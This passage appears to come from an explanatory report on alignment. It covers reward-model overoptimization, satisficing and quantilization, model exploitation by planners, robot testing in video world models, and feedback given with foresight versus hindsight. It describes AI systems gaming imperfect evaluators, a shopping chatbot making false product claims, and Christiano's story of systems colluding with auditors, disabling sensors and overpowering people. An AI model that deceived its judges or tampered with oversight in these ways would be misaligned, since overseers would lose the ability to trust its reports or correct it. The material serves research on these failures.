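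If the error had been normal and independent of true value, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the example with equal variances, rather than falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value were not independent, though they do not rule out that those reward models had heavy-tailed errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

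*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find that it depends on how the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed. They compare the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, then as more answers are sampled, the top score eventually tends to come from the group with the larger spread, even if that group's average is lower. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

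When correct answers have the higher average and wrong answers the larger spread, the wrong ones catch up at roughly:

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, their top score catches up with the top correct score at about 3,000 samples. With a standard deviation of 2, this happens at about 7 samples. An amount of search that is safe for one problem may be far too much for another. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the two groups' score distributions from unlabelled scores and stopping the search before the wrong answers catch up, but their method assumes that the group with the higher average is the correct one. That assumption would fail if plans that only look good scored higher on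 average than plans that are good.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of training data. In their model, the real gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as the square root of K or the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. The right budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the task, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises their upper bound on the gain from selection by less than 40%. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

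Gao's and Aouad's experiments both measure how far a small judge's scores depart from a larger judge's. If the larger judge, the gold model, mistakenly scores a bad answer highly, the results count that answer as good, so the real loss from selection could be larger than the measured loss.

### Searching less hard

Armstrong suggests accepting a world that is good enough instead of the one that scores highest, an approach called *satisficing*. A commenter proposed the simplest version, which is to take the first acceptable world the search comes to, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than taking the best of a fixed number. With the honest plans and fakes from the earlier example, the result depends on the pass mark:

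| Lowest acceptable score | Chance that the accepted plan is a fake | Average score of an accepted honest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 78% | 5.2 |

A pass mark of 3 nearly eliminates the fakes but yields about two points less than the best honest plan among ten million. A pass mark of 5 loses most of this protection. Kwa and colleagues use the same rule as one of their models of selection, so a high pass mark has the same problem with heavy-tailed errors as any other hard selection.

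Satisficing also depends on fakes being rare. If one plan in a thousand were a fake, even a pass mark of 3 would let one through 43% of the time. One commenter thought it a real possibility that fakes are this common among whole worlds, because an AI whose goals are slightly wrong may produce a future that looks attractive and is very bad, and such AIs may be more common than AIs with exactly the right goals. The order of the plans also matters. Another commenter pointed out that nobody would search blindly through so many worlds, and that developers would instead build an AI to find worlds people would rate highly, which amounts to programming it to design a siren world. The first plan from such an AI would not be a random draw, so the percentages in the table would not apply to it.

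Armstrong's other suggestion is to search a small, realistic set. If people had to make 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, there would be 2^25 combinations, or about 33.6 million. He expects such a set to contain an acceptable world and probably no marketing world. The protection must come from the kind of plans in the set, which are ordinary choices whose results nobody has tuned to impress an inspector. The set's size wouldn't be enough, since 33.6 million random plans would contain about 34 fakes if one in a million were fake. Armstrong adds that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that does such tuning. The search can never find a good plan outside the list, however. Drawing fewer worlds at random could also miss good plans, since he guesses that it would take at least a trillion random worlds to find good ones.

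*Quantilization* starts from a distribution of plans that people already trust, such as the plans that competent engineers would propose. The system ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If one trusted plan in a million is a fake, a random choice from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a fake, no matter how high the fakes score or how they fool the judge.

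In the example, plans in the top 1% score about 2.7 on average and those in the top 0.1% about 3.4, compared with 5.3 for the best honest plan among ten million. Narrowing the fraction to 0.1% also raises the possible risk of a fake to one in a thousand per decision. At that risk, a thousand independent decisions have a 63% chance of including at least one fake. Taking the best of a thousand random draws from the trusted distribution has the same limit on risk, because it makes any plan at most a thousand times as likely. Quantilization is therefore not much safer than a modest best-of-N search. Both methods rely on the trusted distribution, and someone has to know how often harmful plans occur in it.

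That distribution also determines how much quality the method gives up. The vault may need a defence that no engineer would propose, and a distribution of engineers' plans would not contain it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, favouring answers that resemble the reward model's training data is too conservative, because it rules out better answers that are slightly unusual. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) tries to lose less quality by selecting aggressively when the scores of the generated answers look light-tailed and cautiously when they look heavy-tailed. However, a few hundred plans for the vault would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million fake, so their scores would look light-tailed.

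## When the forecast itself is wrong

The predictor was right about all three plans in the table. But learned predictors also make mistakes, and a planner can choose a plan because of a mistaken forecast. Suppose a fourth plan drops a steel shutter in front of the robber. The predictor forecasts a diamond on its pedestal, but the shutter will knock the pedestal over and the robber will grab the diamond. While the planner is choosing, this plan looks just like the one that feeds the camera a false picture.

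### Carry out the plan and compare

The two cases differ once the system carries out the plan. After the shutter falls, the camera shows a toppled pedestal instead of the diamond the predictor forecast, so the owner can tell that the forecast was wrong. After the false-picture plan, the diamond appears on her screen as predicted.

| | The diamond is safe | The diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted picture appears | The plan worked | The observation is misleading |
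| A different picture appears | The forecast was wrong but did no harm | The forecast was wrong and the plan failed |

The owner can't tell the two cases in the top row apart. If what she sees differs from the forecast, she knows the forecast was wrong, but a match doesn't prove that the diamond is safe. By the time she can compare them, the robber may also have left with the diamond. If she can rehearse the plan in an empty vault, she can find the error in time. If the result depends partly on chance, she needs many trials, because one failure doesn't refute a forecast of 90% success.

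*GreenWAM* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot model that generates both its actions and a video of their predicted results. The paper reviews 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes. In 19, the predicted video had correctly shown what went wrong, such as a block that the robot never released. The robot's choice of action was at fault in those cases, so better forecasts would not have helped. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from the model misperceiving the scene. Keeping video prediction in the robot's training raised success in altered scenes by 8.0% and made no difference in familiar ones.

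### How a planner finds the predictor's errors

A planner picks the plan with the best forecast, so it favours plans whose results the predictor overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. The largest overestimates are often for plans very unlike those in the training data, because training hasn't corrected the predictor's errors there.

Suppose a robot must lift a cup, and its predictor was trained on thousands of gentle lifts. A gentle lift is worth 80 points, and the forecasts for gentle lifts all fall between 79 and 81. The robot could also flick the cup upwards, which is worth 10 points. The training data contain no flicks, so the forecasts for them are less accurate. Their errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 points, so about nine flicks in a thousand get a forecast above 81. A planner that considers a thousand different flicks will almost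 certainly choose a flick over a gentle lift. The chosen flick will have a forecast of about 107 points but will still be worth 10.

A developer who tested this predictor on gentle lifts would find it nearly perfect. But as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, planning uses the predictor on the situations that the plans lead to, which may differ from those in the training data.

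In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) warn that an agent trained inside a learned predictor can easily find behaviour that looks good there but fails in reality. They compare this to players who use a bug in a video game to collect unlimited lives. To make such exploits harder to find, they used a predictor that gives a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

Researchers call this problem *model exploitation*, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it an exact definition. Write V(*p*) for the real value of a policy *p* and W(*p*) for its value according to the predictor. The predictor is exploitable if there are two policies *p* and *q* such that:

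V(*p*) > V(*q*) but W(*q*) > W(*p*)

The paper proves that when policies may change their behaviour over time, a predictor either ranks all of them correctly or is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies have the same value. A low prediction error therefore doesn't rule out exploitation. But this definition of exploitation counts every reversal in the ranking, even between two policies of almost equal value. The paper also offers a looser definition with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which that kind of exploitation can't occur.

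### Small errors over many steps

Longer plans give errors more chances to matter. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The chance is 5% for a plan of 300 commands, about the length of the vault's plans. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance is 90% for 100 steps and 74% for 300.

Some errors don't matter. A forecast that puts a cup slightly too far to the left may still be right about whether the cup ends up on the shelf. But real errors are rarely independent, because the predictor starts each step from its own predicted picture. One error can therefore lead to a situation unlike anything in the training data, where more errors are likely. According to *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, long forecasts can accumulate errors early and end by showing a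 success when the real attempt fails.

### Testing robots inside video models

Several groups now use video models to test robots. They give the model a real camera picture to start from. The robot's policy chooses an action, the model generates the pictures that should follow, and the policy responds to them as it would to real ones. A person or an AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task.

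In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to forecast the views from four cameras on a two-armed robot. The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Each test lasted eight seconds, and people scored the videos. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones.

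The team then changed the scenes for the strongest policy. The model forecast that adding soft toys to the table would affect performance least, changing the background would affect it more, and asking the robot to pick up an unfamiliar object would affect it most. Real trials confirmed this order, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The model also forecast that a robot told to grab a red block quickly would touch a person's hand. The team saw the same behaviour when it rebuilt the scene with props.

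Predicted success rates can be highly correlated with the real rates and still be wrong. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. The error doesn't affect a developer who only wants to pick the best of the three, but it matters to someone who must decide whether the best one is reliable enough to use.

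Studies have found that generated videos can understate or overstate how often robots succeed. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026), robots succeeded in 66.2% of a random sample of generated videos and in 74.6% of those with the fewest visual anomalies, compared with 79.0% of real trials. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models made putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl and rotating a marker look easier than they were, although each policy had only five real attempts at each task.

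The size of the error can also depend on how good the policy is. For an ordinary video model, *DreamTrue* (2026) fitted this line:

predicted success rate = 0.919 × actual success rate + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91%. The weakest policies were overestimated most because the model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. The paper's own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more closely, cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. But the "actual" rates came from another simulator, so the comparison doesn't cover real robots.

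*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which also models failures, reports closer agreement between predictions and reality. GPT-5 judged the videos, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983 across six policies, with 90 matched sessions per policy.

These comparisons tested how well the video model rated existing policies. The researchers did not search for the policies it rated most highly, as a planner would, and the model's overestimates would do the most damage in such a search.

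### Videos of successes that did not happen

In one generated video from *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), fingers touch an object without gripping it, and the object rises anyway. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the term *optimism bias* for forecasts of success after actions that should fail. They spoiled successful actions, for instance by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early, and measured how often the predicted video showed a failure. Across 12 versions of video models, the scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100.

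A likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successes. After further training on successful demonstrations, one model's score for completing ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92, but its score for showing failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1, a decline that testing only ordinary tasks would have missed.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can come to predict success even for actions that fail. If the training data contain only one action for each starting scene, a model can fit them perfectly while ignoring the action. It can learn, for example, that scenes with a cup end with the cup in the right place. In one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave successful actions an average value of 0.603 and failing actions 0.601.

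To repair such models, Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, ran each altered version, recorded whether it failed, and trained the models on the results. In a test with a real robot arm and a cup, three raters judged that 8 of 15 forecasts for failing actions showed a success before this training, and that none did afterward. In the simulated tasks, the share of failing actions to which the model gave a value above 0.5 fell from about 80% to 30%, though it was as high as 43% in repeat runs.

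A model can become less optimistic without forecasting better. The repaired model also predicted failure for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, the original model gave only 2.5% of failing actions a value above 0.5, but it also predicted failure for almost every successful one. When Xu and colleagues used the forecasts for planning, by picking the best of several candidate actions, the repair had no statistically established benefit.

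Video models can also miss important differences in the starting scene. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to different outcomes. With one pair, seven models showed a ball dropping through a pipe in both videos. The best average score on any simulated task was 13.3%.

Some false successes come from the judge instead of the predictor. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes gave success scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. These videos did not show success, so a better video model would not solve the problem.

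### What ensembles, penalties and replanning can fix

One defence is to train several predictors separately on the same data, which gives an *ensemble*. The predictors tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement, with *k* setting its size:

score = average forecast − *k* × standard deviation of the forecasts

Suppose five predictors forecast 80, 79, 81, 80 and 80 points for a gentle lift of the cup, and 100, 95, 98, 60 and 92 for a flick. The flick has the higher average, 89 against 80. With *k* = 1, the penalty for disagreement lowers the flick's score to about 74 and the lift's to about 79, so the planner chooses the lift. The penalty fails if all the predictors make the same mistake, which may well happen when they all learned from successes. It also lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions that would have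 worked.

Another defence is to forecast only a few steps, take the first action, observe the real result and plan again. Each real observation replaces a predicted one, so errors have less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on a simulated balancing task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning probably explain this. However, the planner does not account for harm beyond its horizon.

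Developers can also retrain the predictor. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data whenever a planner exploits the predictor's mistakes. This works because the real results show where the predictor was wrong.

These defences don't help when the forecast of the observations is accurate. Suppose the vault has five accurate predictors. All five forecast a diamond on the screen after the false-picture plan, because the screen will show one. They agree, so the penalty for disagreement is zero. If the planner works in short steps, each new camera picture matches the forecast, so the planner has no reason to change course. If developers retrain the predictors on the new data, the forecast stays the same, because the plan does produce a picture of a diamond.

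A short horizon might exclude a tampering plan that needs many steps to work, but it would also exclude an honest defence that needs as many. Each method brings the predicted observation closer to the real one, but the plan that produces a false picture still gets a good rating when the two are identical.

### Forecasts of text that an AI might have written

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses using a predictor for something other than planning. A user gives a very capable language model the beginning of a useful document, such as a report in which human researchers solve a hard problem, and the model predicts the rest. But the user can specify only what someone would observe, such as a title, a date or a web address, so she can't specify that a person really wrote the document.

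The most likely author of the document a model is predicting may be another AI system. The more impressive the document a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

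Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10 chance that people will publish a modest result within a year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will publish a complete solution. It also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful AI with harmful goals exists and would publish a misleading document to match either request. The chance that this AI wrote the resulting document is then about 1% if the user asks for the modest result and about 91% if she asks for the complete solution.

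The predictor can produce such a text without having a harmful goal of its own. Even if it is much less capable than the AI it imitates, its best guess at a manipulative document could still do harm. The comparison that exposed the shutter plan can't be made when the document belongs to a hypothetical world, because there will never be a real document to check the forecast against.

The evidence that language models do this is thin. An early GPT-3.5 model continued an article about the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." Hubinger and colleagues find this concerning, but they note that the model's later training may have made it more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

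One proposal from Hubinger and colleagues is to ask for documents from a world in which AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the user can supply only reports of the disaster, which a powerful AI could have faked. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, but an AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. The researchers conclude that such methods can't safely produce work beyond what any conceivable human society could achieve.

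### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it describes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices. If it forecasts a fall and its users sell, the price falls.

Suppose the price will be 100 if the forecast is 90 or more, or if there is no forecast. A lower forecast will make people sell and push the price down to 60. Write *f*(*x*) for the price that follows a forecast of *x*. An accurate forecast must satisfy:

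*f*(*x*) = *x*

Whether the predictor forecasts a share price of 100 or 60, the forecast will come true. If developers score the predictor only on accuracy, both forecasts score equally well, and the shareholders' losses don't count. Comparing a forecast of 60 with the result won't reveal the problem, because the price does fall to 60, but it would not have fallen without the forecast.

A predictor that picks among self-fulfilling forecasts to maximise its accuracy would favour outcomes that are easy to predict. These may be bad, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Users might refuse to act on a forecast that looks disastrous, but they could still act on one that only looks good. Even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can come true. If shareholders read that the price will fall, each does better by selling, though all of them would do better if nobody sold.

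It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce a predictor that considers how its own forecasts affect outcomes. Language models learn from past text, which their forecasts could not have affected. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on such text gives a model no incentive either to consider its influence or to ignore it.

One remedy is to let a random number decide whether anyone will read the forecast, and to ask the model what will happen if nobody does. In the example, the answer is 100. This removes the forecast's direct effect, but other predictors may work out what it would have been, and people may act on those predictors' forecasts instead. Asking only about the past is safer, because a forecast made today can't change last year's prices. But a planner can't use that remedy, since it has to predict the results of its next action.

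## What human judges fail to foresee and to value

Even if the predictor is accurate and nobody tampers with the camera, the vault's owner can be wrong to approve a plan. Suppose she watches a predicted video in which quick-setting resin seals the door, the robber gives up and the diamond stays on its pedestal. She may not know that the resin will corrode the locks within a month, after which nobody can open the vault. Or she may know that the vault will stay sealed for the rest of her life, but overestimate how much she will enjoy owning a diamond she never sees.

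She still rates what she sees by weighting the value of each possibility by its probability, but the possibilities are now the later consequences of what she sees. If she gives the corroded locks a 1% chance when the real chance is 60%, she has the probability wrong, and better information about the resin would correct the mistake. She could also overrate life with a sealed diamond, which is a mistake about value that she could make even with a perfect forecast of everything that will happen to the vault.

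### Advice that pleases at first

A person gives *foresight feedback* when she rates an answer or action before she knows its consequences, and *hindsight feedback* when she rates it once she knows them. Foresight feedback is the usual kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how foresight feedback affects a chatbot that advises shoppers.

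Each customer needed a product with a particular feature and could buy one of three options or nothing. The chatbot had a table of prices and eight features for each product, but the customer could learn the features only by asking. The true value of the conversation depended on the purchase:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

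In one case, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K. Television B cost $1,010, but the table did not give its resolution. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C. Buying C is worth 1, while buying A would have been worth 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

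A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the judge during training. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the one it judged more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice. For hindsight feedback, the simulated customer chose between the shops only after making a purchase and learning whether it met the requirement.

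After training on foresight feedback, one small chatbot earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value was −0.71. Every outcome except an unsuitable purchase is worth at least 0, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average true value rose to 0.18. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

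A customer who rates the conversation on the spot relies on her own beliefs about the product, which the chatbot has just shaped. In the hindsight method, a model instead simulates what happens after the purchase, without using the conversation as evidence about the product. Suppose this model wrongly gives television B a 30% chance of having 8K, when the real chance is 10%. The estimated value of buying B is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, whatever the chatbot told the customer. A customer who believed the chatbot would have expected a value of 1. A badly mistaken simulation could still reward bad advice, but the chatbot can't increase the error by praising the product.

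This may be why a crude simulation was still useful. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator, the true value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested a chatbot of each kind on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the product.

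| | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly preferred the worse one.

The experiment doesn't test foresight alone. The customers couldn't see the features and the chatbot made false claims about them, so part of the harm came from missing information, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. A language model, rather than people, gave the training feedback. In a separate check, the model's choice between shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

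Hindsight also helps only with consequences that somebody simulates. In one failure the researchers report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the one at $950. The customer bought it and found that it met her need. She didn't learn about the cheaper one from the simulated outcome, so she had no reason to lower her rating.

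### How far ahead people can see

A customer discovers a missing feature when she opens the box, but other consequences take years to appear. Someone has to forecast those if waiting isn't possible.

Some people are much better at predicting events than others. Psychologists call the most accurate people in forecasting competitions *superforecasters*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Those eight or so extra months help a lot in choosing a supplier but very little in choosing a form of government.

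Experts can underestimate progress when their subject changes quickly, as happened with forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject specialists who made forecasts in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

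A later panel made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made in late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The leap was smaller than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, at most one each.

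The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked in April and May for predictions of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

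Forecasters don't always err in this direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in another survey, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. AI also changes unusually fast, so these errors probably overstate how badly an engineer would foresee the effects of resin on a lock. But a judge who rates an AI system's plans may often face similarly new consequences.

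### Borrowing foresight from a machine

The owner could ask an AI forecaster what the resin will do. AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

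A ranking from a single cup is weak evidence, and it depends on who else is counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who took part most fully, which is below the middle.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute also concluded that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions with known answers so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison,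 but its objection matters here because people need the most help with long horizons.

A judge also needs a conditional forecast of what will happen *if* the system carries out the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

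A correct conditional forecast can mislead a judge who reads it as a statement about causes. Suppose owners mostly hire guards after receiving threats. Vaults with guards may then be robbed more often than vaults without them, and a forecaster could correctly give a higher chance of robbery for a vault known to have them. But the owner would be wrong to conclude that hiring guards attracts robbers.

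### Foreseeing an event but not how it will feel

Even with better forecasts, the owner could still misjudge how much she will like the predicted events. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake by comparing people's predictions of happiness with later or independent reports of it.

For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked large groups of students in the Midwest and southern California either to rate their own satisfaction with life or to predict the rating of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions expected the Californian to be more satisfied, but those who rated their own lives were equally satisfied in both places. The students making predictions gave too much weight to the climate, which is the obvious difference between the regions but matters less on an ordinary day. Schkade and Kahneman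 call this a *focusing illusion*.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for several years. But former assistant professors who had got tenure were not reliably happier than those who had been refused it. The forecasts and the outcomes came from different people, so the study did not compare anyone's forecast with how that person later felt.

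Later work suggests that some of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Linda Levine and colleagues, 2012) argues that people asked how they will feel in general often answer how they will feel about the event. When the researchers asked people about their feelings towards an election result or an exam grade, both before and after, people no longer overestimated how intense those feelings would be. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the paper left out many studies that contradict its argument. Levine's criticism applies less to the California study, in which everybody rated satisfaction with life as a whole.

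A focusing illusion could do more damage when a planner searches for highly rated plans. If the judge gives too much weight to whatever stands out in a video, the search will favour plans that change conspicuous things, even if people hardly notice the changes a month later.

People also value things other than how they feel. A professor may reasonably want tenure for the freedom it gives her, even if it won't make her happier, and the owner of the diamond may care that it stays in her family. Measuring how happy they are later would not show that either of them is mistaken.

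### Penalties for what comes to light later

Hindsight seems to deal with both kinds of mistake. By the time the owner gives her rating, she knows whether the locks corroded and whether she enjoys owning a diamond she can't see. Liang and colleagues simulated the later outcome, but developers could also wait for the real one.

Paul Christiano's short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) shows how this could end badly. Machine-learning systems run factories, investments and defence, and people can no longer follow what the systems do, so they judge them by results. The early mistakes are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance on the screen keeps rising. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications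 that would report it.

People fix each of these problems with hindsight. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser gets a large penalty. If someone corrects an audit, training uses the corrected figures. The systems learn that a good report today is worth little if something looks wrong next year. People also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would record any attempt to tamper with one.

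A small calculation shows what such penalties can and cannot remove. Suppose a fraudulent plan gains 10 points at first and loses 100 if anyone discovers it before the final review. If the chance of discovery is *p*, its average score is:

10 − 100*p*

The plan gains points on average whenever *p* is below 10%. Moving the review from next month to five years from now raises *p* for most frauds, so that they lose points on average. A fraud that nobody will ever discover has *p* = 0 and still gains all 10 points, no matter how late the review is or how large the penalty is.

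In the story, people eventually can't tell real warnings from false ones. The auditors they train to be sceptical always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way a person would understand, while other auditors always say that all is well. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of parts whose purpose they can't identify. The systems still prevent every disaster that would show up on camera, because their forecasts would include it. The disaster that finally comes leaves no trace in any report. Machines disable the sensors, replace the training data with endless good news, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

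Christiano assumes that all the systems keep trying to make things look good under careful later review, as people trained them to do, so none of this requires a system with a secret aim. The final failure again occurs in the observation channel, because a later review is itself an observation. Liang and colleagues' shoppers were better protected because their chatbot had no influence over the simulation that revealed the outcome.

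Christiano writes that the story makes alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In it, the world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which he finds a bit fast. With more time, people might solve the problems as they arose, and he says little about how much AI systems could help them. He also suspects that a real society would fall into open fraud and confusion much earlier, which would at least be visible.

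### Judging one day at a time

Judging a plan in hindsight has another weakness, even with honest records. The person who rates it later may no longer want what the owner wants now, and a plan can raise its rating by changing what that person wants. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a way for people to judge a plan in advance without having to foresee or evaluate the distant future.

A person judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours or so. She can tell whether she will have eaten, slept and stayed out of danger, provided that someone can answer plain questions about whether the prediction is what it seems. Everything later she leaves to a delegate, who is normally the person she will be tomorrow. The procedure runs as follows:

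1. The AI system considers many possible futures. The person looks at the possible delegates in them and picks the one she would most trust to judge from then on. If tomorrow's self has missed a meal because of one plan and eaten because of another, she picks the one who has eaten.
2. The system predicts which delegate *that* person would pick, and so on for a very long chain.
3. The system takes the action today that it predicts the last delegate would rate most highly.

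Nobody in the chain has to look more than a day or so ahead. The owner doesn't need to know today whether she will care about diamonds in 30 years, because somebody who has had 30 years to think about it will decide. She can also choose someone else as her delegate, for example if she is about to die or thinks a friend would judge more wisely.

Christiano and colleagues also separate the person who rates a future from the people who live in it. Each delegate compares possible futures by asking the present AI system about them, so making the people in a future easy to please would not raise that future's rating.

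The proposal depends on substantial assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI system gathers resources and keeps options open for them. People must accept a future in which AI takes care of the basics and mostly waits for them to work out what is good. People and the system must both be able to at least match the proposal's reasoning about the situation. However, the system doesn't have to predict in detail what people will think far in the future, because it may be enough to recognise that they would be unhappy to find they had lost control.

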